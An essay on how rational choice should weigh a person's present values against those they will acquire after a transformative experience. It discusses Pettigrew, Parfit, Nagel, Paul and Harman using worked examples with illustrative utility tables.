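# Whose preferences count when an experience changes what a person values

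## Choices that change the values by which they are judged

Some decisions change what the person making them values. People who become parents, emigrate or enter an absorbing profession often acquire new priorities, and they then judge the decision by standards they did not have when they made it. Philosophers who write about prudence, the part of practical reasoning that concerns a person's own life, ask which standards should govern such a decision. The question belongs partly to the theory of well-being and partly to decision theory, the formal study of rational choice.

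Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a woman named Aneri who has been offered a place on a police training programme and a job as a conservation officer with her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves limited room for self-direction, since she would mostly follow protocols set by committees she does not sit on, and police work leaves hardly any. Given her present values, conservation would suit her and policing would frustrate her. But she knows that people tend to absorb the values of their workplaces. If she trains for the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and then the job will not frustrate her. Pettigrew adds that police work might fit her later values "very slightly better" than conservation fits her present ones.

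Pettigrew gives no numbers for the case, so the utilities below, which measure how much a person values an outcome, are illustrative. They are based on the assumption that the change in Aneri is certain.

| | Aneri now, and later if she chooses conservation | Aneri later, if she joins the police |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation work | 6 | 2 |
| Police work | 3 | 7 |

We can describe Aneri as having different selves, where a self is a person during a period when their values stay the same. This does not imply that the applicant and the officer are two people. On her pre-change values, which she holds before police work alters her, conservation has a utility of 6 and police work 3, while on her post-change values conservation has 2 and police work 7. Comparing the officer's 7 with the applicant's 6 also assumes that both selves' utilities lie on one scale, and that assumption needs its own defence.

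### Where expected utility theory runs out

The orthodox account of rational choice is expected utility theory, which uses a person's utilities and her credences, or degrees of belief from 0 to 1. For each option, she multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by her credence that the option will lead to it, then adds up the products. She picks an option with the highest total. Suppose Aneri is uncertain about the change, with a credence of 0.8 that police work will alter her values and 0.2 that it will not. If she scores both outcomes by her present utilities, joining the police comes to (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 3) = 3, well below the 6 for conservation. If she scores the outcome in which she changes by the utility she will then assign to it, joining comes to (0.8 × 7) + (0.2 × 3) = 6.2, slightly above conservation. Both calculations are correct, and better evidence about the effects of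 police training would not help her choose between them, because the theory starts from a utility function and does not specify whether it should come from her present or future self.

Perhaps Aneri's present utilities already take her later selves into account. If she cares now about the officer she may become, that concern is part of what she values now. Pettigrew, who credits this challenge to the philosopher Sarah Moss, concedes the point to anyone who treats preferences as basic and derives credences and utilities from them, since any regard Aneri has for her later self will show up in her preferences. He takes the opposite view, that credences and utilities are real states of mind and preferences arise out of them, because people seem to think first about what the world is like and what they value, and only then form a preference. On this view, Aneri has *local utilities*, which record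 what one self values at one time. She still needs *decision utilities*, the ones she should use when choosing, and it is an open question how these should draw on the local utilities of her several selves.

The disagreement over whether preferences are basic probably matters less than it seems to. Someone who takes them as basic can describe Aneri's preference between the two jobs once she has formed it. But while she is still deciding, she has to ask how far the values she would have as an officer should shape that preference, which is the same question in other words.

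### Changes of value and changes of taste

Some changes in what a person wants don't raise the problem. Pettigrew imagines that on Monday he enjoys lemon sorbet more than dark chocolate ice cream, and that by Friday his taste has reversed. On Monday a friend offers to deliver a tub of one or the other on Friday. He should obviously ask for the chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating throughout the week, and only the source of that pleasure changes. Similarly, someone who expects $10 to buy more than £10 by Friday, though it buys less on Monday, would ask for Friday's payment in dollars without any change in what they value. Pettigrew's brother made a comic version of the mistake of judging future food by present taste. He hated broccoli and refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it.

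Perhaps every apparent change of values is like this. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to explain addiction and the power of advertising without supposing that people's underlying tastes change. To treat Aneri the same way, one has to find something she values all along, and her case has no obvious counterpart to the pleasure of eating. The likeliest candidate is getting whatever she endorses at the time. One could then rate each career by how far it gives her, at each moment, what she endorses then, and police work would score higher, 7 to 6.

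Pettigrew accepts that this proposal is workable but thinks it makes a change of values too easy to justify. Anyone who followed it would take any option that left her even slightly more satisfied, however deeply it changed her. Whether or not he is right, the proposal is a contestable answer to the conflict and does not dissolve it, because it leaves Aneri's present opinion of a police career out of the judgment of how good that career would be. Unlike the ice-cream eater, who has no objection on Monday to eating chocolate on Friday, Aneri objects now to a police career. Her 3 for police work is her present judgment of that working life as a whole, including the contentment she expects to find in it.

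### Big decisions and transformative experiences

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about such cases before Pettigrew did. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she likened decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. Her mid-1980s essay *Opting* had already described the kind of big decision that concerned her most, which she called opting. She gave it four features. It is likely to transform the core of a person's beliefs and utilities. It is irrevocable, or prohibitively hard to reverse. The person is aware of both facts and believes that the choice is genuine. The rejected option keeps a "shadow presence" in the person's later life, as a possible yardstick for how well that life has gone. Her examples include Edward VIII giving up the throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted young person who could become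 either a concert pianist or a nuclear physicist.

Opting differs from conversion and drifting because the person is aware of making a transformative choice. A convert undergoes a similar transformation but feels compelled, and does not see the turning point as a choice between real alternatives. A drifter makes a series of small decisions and sees only in retrospect that together they determined the course of a life. Ullmann-Margalit was troubled by how opting affects what she called a person's "rationality base", the beliefs and desires by which one assesses whether an action is rational. Someone who opts replaces their rationality base with a new one, but has only the old one to reason from before the choice.

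Aneri's choice only partly fits this definition. She could presumably resign from the force, and nothing in the story suggests that she would keep thinking about conservation work for the rest of her life. The conflict between her selves does not depend on the choice being irreversible or on the rejected option staying in her mind. Such a conflict can arise even when no choice causes the change, because values also shift with age. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, must decide now whether to commit himself to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children.

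L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) brought the subject a much larger readership. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul 2019), a later summary of the book's argument, distinguishes two effects an experience can have. It is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way. It is *personally transformative* if it changes a core preference, or something else central to what the person cares about. Transformative experiences in Paul's strict sense do both, and her main real-life example is having a first child. The first taste of durian, an example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, has only the epistemic effect. Being told that the fruit smells like dead rats will not teach a newcomer what it is like to eat, or how much they will value it, but tasting it does not change anyone's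 priorities in life.

An epistemic change teaches a person a utility that they could not have worked out beforehand, so that utility is missing from the calculation when they choose. A personal change instead leaves them with two utilities for the same outcome, one based on their preferences before the change and one on their preferences after it. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, also separate the difficulty of predicting what an experience will be worth from the question of which preferences a rational decision should rest on. Even if Aneri had grown up in a family of police officers and knew precisely how much she would come to like the work, she would still have to decide whether to enter 3 or 7 as its utility.

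Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about how serious a problem this is for decision theory. Cass Sunstein holds that opting poses serious challenges because the person's preferences and values change. In *Transformative Choices*, Ruth Chang denies that the cases of Ullmann-Margalit and Paul, in which some event after the choice transforms the chooser, create difficulties for the standard approaches. Chang may well be right about the formal theory, which can accommodate either of Aneri's two calculations, but that does not settle which one Aneri should use.

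### What is good, what is rational, and what others should consult

In a note to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who was reluctant to become a father. His friends had grown boring once they had children, and he feared that the same would happen to him. He eventually had a child and did become boring, and he was happy. Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he chose rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" Her questions are apt because whether he chose "rightly" involves at least three separate questions, which discussions of changing values often fail to distinguish.

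One question is which life would go better for the person. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Krister Bykvist, 2007) addresses this. Another is what it is rational for the person to choose, given what they believe and value, which is the subject of Pettigrew's book. A third is what someone acting for the person should consult, such as a friend giving advice or an official designing a policy. In a 2021 post for the blog Open for Debate, Pettigrew notes that changing values raise problems for individuals facing major choices, and further problems for a society deciding when governments may legitimately intervene in people's lives.

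An answer to one of these questions does not by itself settle the others. Suppose a police career would be the better life for Aneri, by 7 to 6. It may still be rational for her to turn it down, if rationality means acting on what one values now. And a careers adviser who is convinced that policing would be better for her might still be wrong to steer her towards it, since she came for help with her decision and did not ask anyone to change her values.

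The questions are easy to confuse because, as long as a person's values don't change, the same values can be used to answer all of them. Phillip Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, treated the claim that someone had led a prudent life as an objective claim rather than an evaluation, at least so far as that person's own concept of the good was determinate. He immediately saw that this was difficult to apply because a person's concept of the good at one time may conflict radically with their concept of it at another.

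### Approval and regret

The direction in which values change also matters. In one of Bykvist's examples, a person could be an academic philosopher in Oxford or a fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life they take up. Aneri would likewise favour police work if she became a police officer, and would go on favouring conservation, with her values unchanged, if she became a conservation officer.

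In other cases, people will prefer whichever option they did not choose. Bykvist also describes an unmarried person who knows that marrying would give them perfectionist ideas about marriage. Their own marriage would fall short of these ideas, so they would prefer to be single, but if they stay single, they will prefer to be married. Pettigrew gives a similar example about Cheragh, who has had a novel in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards. The finished book would meet her present standards but not the higher ones, so she would wish she had not written it. If she does not write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had written it because she will know the book would have met them.

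Predicting later approval therefore cannot settle either choice, because Aneri would approve of either option and Cheragh would regret both. The options may still not be equally good, since a prediction of approval or regret alone leaves out how strong it would be. Aneri might be mildly content as a fiddler but delighted as a philosopher, and one of Cheragh's regrets might be much fainter than the other.

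### The rival answers

The most conservative answer is that the values a person holds when choosing should decide, so Aneri should take the conservation job. On the hindsight view, a choice is right if the person will endorse it with the values it gives them, and either job would meet that test for her. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, judges a life by how the person feels about it while leading it, and on the illustrative numbers the police job then scores 7 and the conservation job 6. Other philosophers look for a standard above all the selves, such as a single correct set of values or the person's own preferences about which values to have. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that the usual notion of rational choice applies to these cases at all. Pettigrew proposes a weighted sum of the values of past, present and future selves, so the answer for Aneri depends on how much weight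 her possible future self as a police officer receives.

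## The values held at the time of choice

On the most conservative answer, Aneri should take the conservation job because she now rates it 6 and police work 3. The 7 she would give police work as an officer doesn't count, however likely police training is to change her.

Valuing self-direction partly means wanting some of it in one's working life and being reluctant to swap that want for another that is easier to satisfy. Aneri may therefore have reason to rely on her present values, even though the officer she would become will have to do the job. If a drug could make her enjoy following orders, she probably wouldn't think it answered her doubts about the police. Training works more slowly and leaves her more chance to resist, but it too would remove her objection without answering it. Pettigrew, who wants a theory that can give later values some weight, likewise asks what it would mean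 to value something if one were happy to give it up for any values that were easier to satisfy.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the idea its fullest defence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to what he calls a *present-aim theory*, a person's reasons for acting depend on what they want, or would rationally want, at the time of acting. Its main rival in his book is the *self-interest theory*, according to which each person's supremely rational aim is that their own life go as well as possible.

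### Attacking the self-interest theory from two sides

Parfit leaves open what makes a life go well. It might be pleasure, the fulfilment of the person's desires, or a list of goods such as knowledge and the development of one's abilities. On any of these views, a self-interested person must give equal weight to every part of their future. On the desire view, they must also predict what they would come to want in each life open to them. Aneri would have to count the wants of the police officer she might become as fully as her present ones. Since police work would satisfy those future wants well, she could easily end up joining the police.

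The self-interest theory is therefore neutral between times but partial between persons. Under this theory, Aneri is allowed to care more about herself than about strangers, but not more about what she wants now than about what she will want in ten years. Impartial morality is neutral in both respects, and the present-aim theory is neutral in neither. Parfit thinks the self-interest theory's combination is unstable, and he draws on both of the other theories to argue against it.

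In a moral example, Parfit imagines choosing a painful death to save several other people. He knows the facts, is thinking clearly, and wants this more than anything else. If he had refused, he would have felt no lasting remorse and the rest of his life would have been well worth living, so the choice is plainly worse for him. A self-interest theorist has to call it irrational. This assumes that concern for one's own interests is more rational than any other concern, which Parfit denies. Wanting to save others seems to him no less rational, and he says the same of an artist's desire to produce a masterpiece. He concedes that he cannot prove this.

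Parfit's other argument, the *appeal to full relativity*, develops a hint from the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. An impartial moralist can ask an egoist why his own happiness should count for more than anyone else's. The egoist can reply that he is asking what *he* has reason to do, and that something can be a reason for him without being a reason for everyone. But he is also asking what to do *now*, and "now" picks out the time of deliberation just as "I" picks out the person deliberating. If a reason can have force for one person and not for others, it can also have force for that person at one time and not at others. The egoist may answer that his later reasons already give him reasons now. Parfit suggests that an argument strong enough to show this may also show that reasons carry over between persons, as Thomas Nagel once argued, and impartial morality would then defeat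 egoism.

The obvious weak point is the analogy between "I" and "now". Every later time in Aneri's life will at some point be "now" for her, but no other person will ever be "I" for her. Parfit attributes this objection to an opponent and grants that it has some force. He answers that a present-aim theorist can accept a requirement to care equally about all parts of one's life, as long as that concern need not take priority over all others.

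How strongly the argument supports present values depends on which of two claims we draw from it. The weaker claim, that reasons *can* be relative to the time of acting, is enough to rebut a self-interest theorist who calls Aneri irrational for turning down the police job. Only the stronger claim, that reasons *must* be relative to that time, rules out the view that the values she would have as an officer give her some reason now, whether or not she cares about them. An analogy between two words gives this stronger claim little support.

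### Which present desires count

Parfit distinguishes three versions of the present-aim theory. On the *instrumental* version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires, with stronger desires counting for more and desires for mere means left out. No desire is open to criticism on this version, so if Aneri's settled wants favour conservation, Aneri has most reason to choose it.

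The *deliberative* version relies on what the person would want, at the time of acting, if they knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. Suppose Aneri has an inaccurate idea of police work, and accurate information would raise her score for it from 3 to 6.5. She would then have most reason to join, and her reason would still come from her present self, better informed. The deliberative version allows for learning about the police but not for becoming the kind of person that police work produces. The two are hard to separate, though, where a person can find out what a job is like only by doing it for long enough to be changed.

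The *critical* version adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and that others may be rationally required. Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about time, the calendar or who will be suffering. If his indifference survives clear thinking, a deliberative theorist has to accept his choice as rational. Parfit thinks it is plainly irrational, and he accepts the critical version for reasons like this.

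This makes the view he ends up with less conservative than its name suggests. He says that every possible theory about rationality is a version of the critical theory, including the self-interest theory, on which concern for one's own interests is supremely rational. Accepting the critical theory therefore settles little about Aneri until we know which desires it rules out or requires. If she must care equally about all the parts of her life, as Parfit allows, she has to care how well things would go for the officer she would become. If policing would be the better life for her, by 7 to 6, that is some reason to choose it. The case for conservation would then have to rest on her other concerns, such as her attachment to self-direction. The verdict of 6 against 3 follows directly only from the instrumental version, and from the deliberative version if good information leaves her scores roughly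 unchanged.

### Ideals and mere preferences

Parfit separately considers desires that rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting. He borrows an example from Nagel, in which a young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel described two ways the man could settle how much his future values should count now. The man might be so convinced that those values are worthless that he gives them no weight. Or he might treat both sets of values as preferences, under a higher principle of living in the style of one's choice, which would give him reason to keep open the paths to respectability.

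A self-interest theorist has to recommend the second response. The young man should not sign petitions or support political movements if this might seriously embarrass his conservative middle-aged self, unless an impartial calculation favours doing so. He may discount his later values because he might never acquire them, but not because he finds them contemptible. Parfit calls this "clearly irrational" and thinks it may even be logically impossible, since the man would be giving the same weight to what he believes justified and what he believes worthless. Similarly, a person can consistently say that something is true and that they will one day stop believing it, but they cannot honestly say that it is true and that they don't believe it now.

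Parfit concludes that when a person's reasons come from their values or ideals, rationality requires them to put the ones they hold at present first. Later values can still have some weight under this view, and the phrase about refusing them any claim is Nagel's. But if the young man thinks his later ideals are worthless, and not just somewhat less good, he has no grounds for giving them any weight as ideals. Parfit's conclusion is also about what it is rational to do given one's beliefs, which he distinguishes from what one has most reason to do. Someone who drinks poisoned wine with no cause to suspect the poison is not irrational, although drinking it is not what they have most reason to do. Similarly, the young man may be rational to dismiss his later ideals even if he is wrong about them.

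Parfit considers the objection that a person might expect to grow wiser. He replies that someone who can predict a particular change of mind, and believes it will be an improvement, has in effect already changed their mind. If they expect to be corrupted instead, they should trust their earlier judgement. Parfit notes that many poets make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their selected poems. A more general objection is that it seems arrogant to assume that one's present ideals are right. Parfit takes this seriously, but observes that it is just as arrogant to assume that the best ideals are one's own. Anyone who follows the doubt through will give equal weight to the ideals of everyone they think is as likely to be right, and no special weight to those of their future self.

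How far this helps Aneri depends on why she values self-direction. If she thinks a life spent following orders is a lesser life, she is in the young man's position. If she just likes making her own decisions, she can't dismiss the officer's opposite preference as mistaken. People often shift their concern from one worthwhile thing to another without judging that the new one matters more. For changes of that kind, Parfit relies on a different argument, about desires that a person has already lost.

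### Whether present preferences already contain the answer

A defender of present values can accept that Aneri may care a good deal about the officer she would become. On the challenge that Pettigrew credits to Moss, her present utilities already reflect that care, so there would be no further question about how much weight the officer should get.

Pettigrew concedes this to anyone who treats preferences as basic. A mathematical result called a representation theorem shows that if a person's ranking of her options meets certain conditions, there are credences and utilities whose expected utilities reproduce that ranking. On this view, Aneri's utilities are just the numbers that fit her ranking, so if concern for the officer moves police work to the top, the numbers change to match.

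On his own view, utilities are states of mind that come before a person's preference ranking. A new experience may change what she values and therefore what she prefers. So Aneri can sensibly ask how to form a ranking from her current values and those she would have as an officer.

One can also resist the challenge without taking sides on the nature of utilities. Even if present preferences contain weights for later selves, one can still ask whether those weights are right. On the instrumental theory, the only answer is that they are Aneri's weights, because a person's ultimate concerns are beyond criticism. On the critical theory, the weights can be criticized, and a person who gave her later self no weight might be open to the same criticism as the man who ignores future Tuesdays. The claim that present preferences settle everything is close to a formal version of the instrumental theory,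 so Parfit's reasons for moving beyond that theory are also reasons to doubt the claim.

### Values worth outgrowing

If only present values count, a person with poor values may have no reason to acquire better ones. Pettigrew wants it to be rational to escape one's current values, and fears that "parochialism or conservatism" will otherwise set in.

*Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Susanne Burri, 2022) reverses one of Pettigrew's examples. In the published book, Fernando can pledge a tenth of his pension to charity, but once retired he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew argues that he should bind himself to give it away. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and knows that in retirement she will prefer to give to charity. Burri finds it at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later values more weight because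 they are morally better. Burri is arguing against Pettigrew's proposal that people give more weight to the selves who are psychologically closer to them, but her example tells more strongly against a view on which Fernanda's later values get no weight at all.

A critical present-aim theorist can hold that everyone is rationally required to care about the needs of others, whether or not they do. Fernanda would then have a reason to choose charity now. That reason would not depend on her coming change of heart, since she would have it even if she were going to want portraits until she died. The theory can also leave out desires that a person wishes they did not have, which helps people who already want to outgrow their values.

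Someone who is content with poor values and regards better ones as a decline is harder to help. Parfit's point about growing wiser does not apply to her, since she does not expect to. His comparison with belief, which he used effectively against the self-interest theory, also seems to fail here. People with false beliefs usually have reason, by their own standards, to look for evidence that might correct them, but people with poor values often have no comparable reason to seek out experiences that would improve them, because they would see the change as making them worse. This is a real weakness of the conservative answer. It is less serious for someone who expects to improve but cannot say how, because she can avoid commitments that would be hard to undo.

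### Living with the result

The conservative answer also permits choices that a person can foresee having to live with and regret. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* describes someone who is told that life in a wheelchair is a huge sacrifice for a present feeling of freedom, and who replies that they don't care at all. On the instrumental theory, their future pain gives them no reason to be careful unless it would frustrate some other present desire. A critical theorist can call the indifference irrational, since the pain will be just as bad when it comes.

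The matter is less simple with ideals. Nagel's young man may think status worthless and still recognise that his older self will be miserable without it. Misery makes a life worse on any plausible account of well-being. If he has to care about every part of his life, he has some reason to spare his older self that misery, even if he does not respect the values that would cause it. Parfit's argument does not settle how much this reason should count against the young man's present ideals.

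Nagel objected more directly that, on the instrumental theory, a person may have reason to "lay traps and insurmountable obstacles in the way of my future self". Parfit admits that on any present-aim theory it can be rational to do now what it will later be rational to undo, and that a person who always acts on present desires may, over time, do worse even at fulfilling the desires they have at each moment. But he finds no inconsistency in this, because the reasons belong to different times. Self-interested people can likewise have reason to undo one another's work, and would all do better by following some form of morality, yet self-interest theorists do not think this refutes their theory. This reply is effective against self-interest theorists, but, as Parfit acknowledges, it leaves open the conclusion that the present-aim and self-interest theories are both wrong, and that reasons should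 be neutral between persons as well as times.

He also denies that later regret proves a choice irrational. He imagines borrowing a large sum to help people in great distress, which commits him to years of work in a profession he detests. He then gets to know a second group in equal need and wants to help them more than the first. He has repaid too little of the loan to borrow again, so he can't help them, and he regrets taking it out. He says the loan was still rational, given what he wanted at the time. That seems right, but nothing in the example suggests that he foresaw the regret, and a person who does foresee it has more to explain.

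Aneri does not have to explain anything like this, because if she takes the conservation job, her values stay as they are and she never becomes the officer who would have thought it a mistake. Fernando's values will change whatever he decides, like those of the Russian nobleman in a related example of Parfit's. If he binds himself now, then throughout his retirement part of his pension will go to causes he no longer puts first.

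## The values held after the change

One reason to let post-change values decide is that the later self, like Fernando in retirement, has to live with the result. Another is that the later self knows things the earlier one can only guess at. Pettigrew writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He would dislike having less time for his friends, but he has watched some people become parents and come to value time with their child more than time with friends. Unlike him, they know what being a parent is like. Someone thinking of moving to a city would ask the people who live there, and a person's own later opinion of parenthood looks like the same kind of advice.

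The comparison assumes that the residents like their city for reasons a newcomer would share. It also treats the later self as an adviser whom the earlier self could ignore. A more ambitious argument would give the later self's reasons some authority over the present choice, whatever the earlier self wants.

### Nagel's argument about future reasons

Thomas Nagel made this argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) against the desire theory, associated with David Hume, which bases reasons on present desires, as Parfit's instrumental version does. On this theory, foreseeing a future desire does not by itself give anyone a reason to act now. *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh 2001) lists the consequences that Nagel finds absurd. A person might have reason to obstruct their future self, and might also have no reason to prepare for something they know they will want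 to do.

Someone who will be in Italy in July will then have reason to speak Italian, so they seem to have reason to take lessons in March, even if they have no desire to. A desire theorist can reply that the traveller already wants, in March, to enjoy the trip. Nagel objected that if present desires about the future are enough to create reasons, then so is a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow, and he thought this a clear case of irrationality. Desire theorists can't dismiss all present desires about the future, because they need them to explain prudence. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) argues that the theory, correctly understood, can account for both prudent conduct and other conduct that springs from these desires.

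Nagel holds instead that reasons are timeless. If there is a reason for the traveller to speak Italian in July, there is also a reason, at any date, to do whatever will promote this. The traveller may well come to want the lessons, but that desire results from recognising the reason and does not create it. Adrian Piper emphasises in *Nagel's Internalism* that, on this account, future interests can motivate present action without any present desire in between.

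The argument for timelessness starts from how people think of themselves. Someone who expects to go on existing regards the present as one time among others, all equally real. In July the traveller will judge "I have reason to speak Italian now" and be moved to act. In March they can already judge, without referring to the present, that they have reason to speak Italian in July. If that judgement leaves them completely unmoved, Nagel thinks they are treating their July self as less real than their March self.

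MacIntosh replies that demanding more prudence than the desire theory does would disrespect the reasons people have in the present. He also argues that conflicts between a rational person's present and future values are limited, because their present values govern which new ones they may acquire. Valuing something usually makes it more likely to come about, so people should usually keep the values they have. One exception is a man who wants to attract women and would do better at it if he stopped wanting to. MacIntosh's argument may hold for people who revise their values for reasons, but Fernando's values will change with age and Aneri's through habit, so the conflicts remain.

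If Nagel is right that reasons are timeless, Fernando's later wish to provide for his children gives him some reason now, but his present reason to help charities will still hold when he retires. The argument supports giving weight to reasons from every part of a life, without favouring the later ones. It helps even less in Aneri's case. The traveller will be in Italy in July with or without lessons, but Aneri will have an officer's reasons only if she joins the police, so a requirement to respect her future reasons can't settle which reasons she should acquire.

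### "I'll be glad I did it"

On the hindsight view, later endorsement makes a choice right. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines the inference behind this view. One evening she was deciding whether to work on her paper or see a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and she concluded that she should work. Her reasoning seems good, but the same reasoning seems bad when a fourteen-year-old uses it to decide whether to have a baby. The girl knows that she would love the child and would not wish that she had waited, so she concludes that she should conceive now.

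By "glad", Harman means that the person prefers what happened to what would otherwise have happened, whether or not they feel happy about it. She sets aside cases in which the later preference would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence, such as that of someone who takes a drug that makes them pleased with terrible decisions. The fourteen-year-old's later preference has neither fault. To get from gladness to a conclusion about what to do, the argument needs a premise that people usually leave unstated:

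1. If I do this, I will later prefer to have done it, and that preference will be reasonable and free of misleading evidence.
2. If I reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be in no worse position to judge, I should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to do this.
4. So I should do it.

Harman calls the second premise Reflection for Desires, modelled on a principle about belief. If I know that tomorrow, with at least as much evidence as I have today, I will reasonably be 90 per cent confident of rain, it seems that I should be 90 per cent confident now, because my later self is in effect an expert on the question. She points out that the principle for desires strictly applies only to someone who has already settled on a choice, since a person who hasn't can't predict which preference they will have. This already makes it an odd guide for someone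 who is still deciding.

She argues that the two principles differ because beliefs always aim at the truth, which does not change over time, while what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love, which does change. The teenager who becomes a mother may come to see that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, but she can still reasonably prefer that her daughter exists. Before she conceives, she has no daughter to love, and nothing else makes it reasonable to prefer conceiving at fourteen.

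Harman rejects the objection that love has warped the mother's judgement and that the mother ought to prefer whatever would have been better. Harman seems right. The mother is not mistaken about how hard the early years were, and wishing her daughter out of existence would not make her more rational. Harman also defends a stronger claim, that a person can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. In her example, parents decide against giving their deaf baby a cochlear implant, an electronic device that gives some deaf people access to sound, and later love the adult their child has become. She assumes that being deaf is considerably worse than being able to hear. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, denies that she has shown this and thinks the parents may have chosen correctly. The stronger claim depends on how that dispute is resolved, but the case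 against Reflection for Desires does not, since the fourteen-year-old is already a counterexample.

### Why love makes gladness poor evidence

Pettigrew's character Deborah faces a similar choice. She has decided to have a baby and could try to conceive now or in three months. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits, the virus and the risk will be gone. She currently much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably bond so strongly with the child that she would not exchange them for any other, including the healthy child she would have had by waiting, who would have come from a different egg and sperm.

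Deborah could predict that she will be glad she conceived now and conclude that doing so is at least permissible. How much this prediction should influence her depends on how likely she would be to feel glad even if the choice were a bad one. Suppose, for illustration, that the writer choosing between her paper and a film thinks either is equally likely to be better. If working is better, there is a 0.9 chance that she will be glad she worked, and if it isn't, the chance is only 0.2. Learning that she will be glad should then raise her credence that working is better from 0.5 to about 0.82. Deborah's chance of being glad, however, might be 0.95 whether conceiving now is wise or foolish, because she will love the child in either case. If so, learning that she will be glad should not change her opinion.

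A person can be *more* glad of a choice she should not have made. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off, and she knows that she should not have one. Yet if she did, she would find the thought of that child not existing unbearable. If she didn't, she would be only mildly glad of her decision because, as Harman says, prudence doesn't stir feelings as intense as love does.

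### Choices that everyone endorses or regrets

Deborah will also be glad if she waits, since she will love that child too. Aneri will likewise endorse whichever job she takes. Philosophers call such choices self-reinforcing. Cheragh will regret whichever option she takes, because writing her novel would raise her literary standards. Her choice is called self-frustrating, and Bykvist's marriage dilemma is another example. The table uses Aneri's utilities from earlier and adds illustrative ones for Deborah and Cheragh.

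| Choice | Later utility of the chosen option | Later utility of the rejected option, on the same values | Later attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aneri takes the conservation job | 6 | 3 | Glad |
| Aneri joins the police | 7 | 2 | Glad |
| Deborah conceives now | 9 | 4 | Glad |
| Deborah waits | 9 | 2 | Glad |
| Cheragh writes the novel | 3 | 5 | Regret |
| Cheragh does not write it | 4 | 7 | Regret |

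If later gladness made an option mandatory, Aneri would have to take both jobs. Pettigrew therefore separates two versions of the argument. Showing that an option is mandatory also requires that the person would not be glad of the alternative, while gladness alone might be enough to show that an option is permissible. The mandatory version then does not apply to Aneri or Deborah. Under the permissible version, both of Aneri's jobs and both of Deborah's options are permissible, although Deborah plainly ought to wait. If gladness is also necessary for a choice to be right, neither of Cheragh's options is right, though she has to take one of them.

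One of Pettigrew's two objections to the reasoning is that it ignores what the person values now. He illustrates this with a choice between a spy thriller and a romantic novel. He would be equally glad of having read whichever he chose, but at present he strongly prefers the romance, so that preference should break the tie. Deborah's later utilities are also equal, at 9 each, so her present preference for waiting settles the matter.

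Pettigrew also objects that the reasoning compares the wrong utilities. He imagines choosing between a bleak book and a frothy one with no present preference. He would end up glad of whichever he read. But the bleak book would lower his spirits so much that he would give it a low utility and the frothy book an even lower one. After reading the frothy book, he would give it a high utility, so he should obviously read that one. In the table, the hindsight view compares the two numbers in a row. Pettigrew says we should instead compare the numbers in the first column, which show how each option would score with the values it produces. On that comparison, police work beats conservation by 7 to 6 for Aneri, and leaving the novel unwritten beats writing it by 4 to 3 for Cheragh. Neither result is final, because Pettigrew also counts present values, and Aneri and Cheragh each now prefer the other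 option.

The objections rely on Pettigrew's theory of how to combine the values of different selves. He admits that a conflict with his theory would not by itself refute the hindsight view, but he thinks his diagnosis is convincing once we see it. The diagnosis is convincing for the thriller and the bleak novel, where the right choice is clear without a theory.

A more demanding principle avoids these examples. Perhaps a person should do something if they will reasonably be glad of it if they do it, and will reasonably regret it if they don't. Harman says that none of her cases refutes this principle, and she leaves it open. Pettigrew has a case that would refute it. He can read a book about two friends or one about a large group. Whichever he reads, he will prefer to have read the one about the group, but that book will leave him miserable and the other will leave him happy. If he is indifferent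 now, then on his theory he should read about the two friends. That seems right for an evening's reading, where his mood is mostly what matters. It would be harder to accept for a choice between careers, if whichever one a person took, they would later think they should have taken the career they should reject on his theory.

### Learning and alteration

Pettigrew concludes that the reasoning is "always deeply mistaken", even about whether to go for a run or watch a film. Harman thinks that later gladness is usually good evidence that a choice is right, though it does not make the choice right. This more modest claim can survive his objections. The two comparisons can give different results only when the choice affects the person's values. The writer will judge the paper and the film by the same standards whichever she picks, so if she would be glad of having worked, working also scores higher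 in the first column.

Harman's list of facts that cancel the evidence includes unreasonable gladness, misleading evidence, love, and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last matters most for Aneri. Harman's example closest to Aneri's case is someone who doesn't mind being lazy and likes challenging authority. In peacetime, they consider joining the Army Reserves, knowing that service would make them tough and respectful and that they would come to value these traits. Harman thinks it would be a mistake for them to join on the grounds that they will be glad they did, though she concedes that the mistake is less obvious here.

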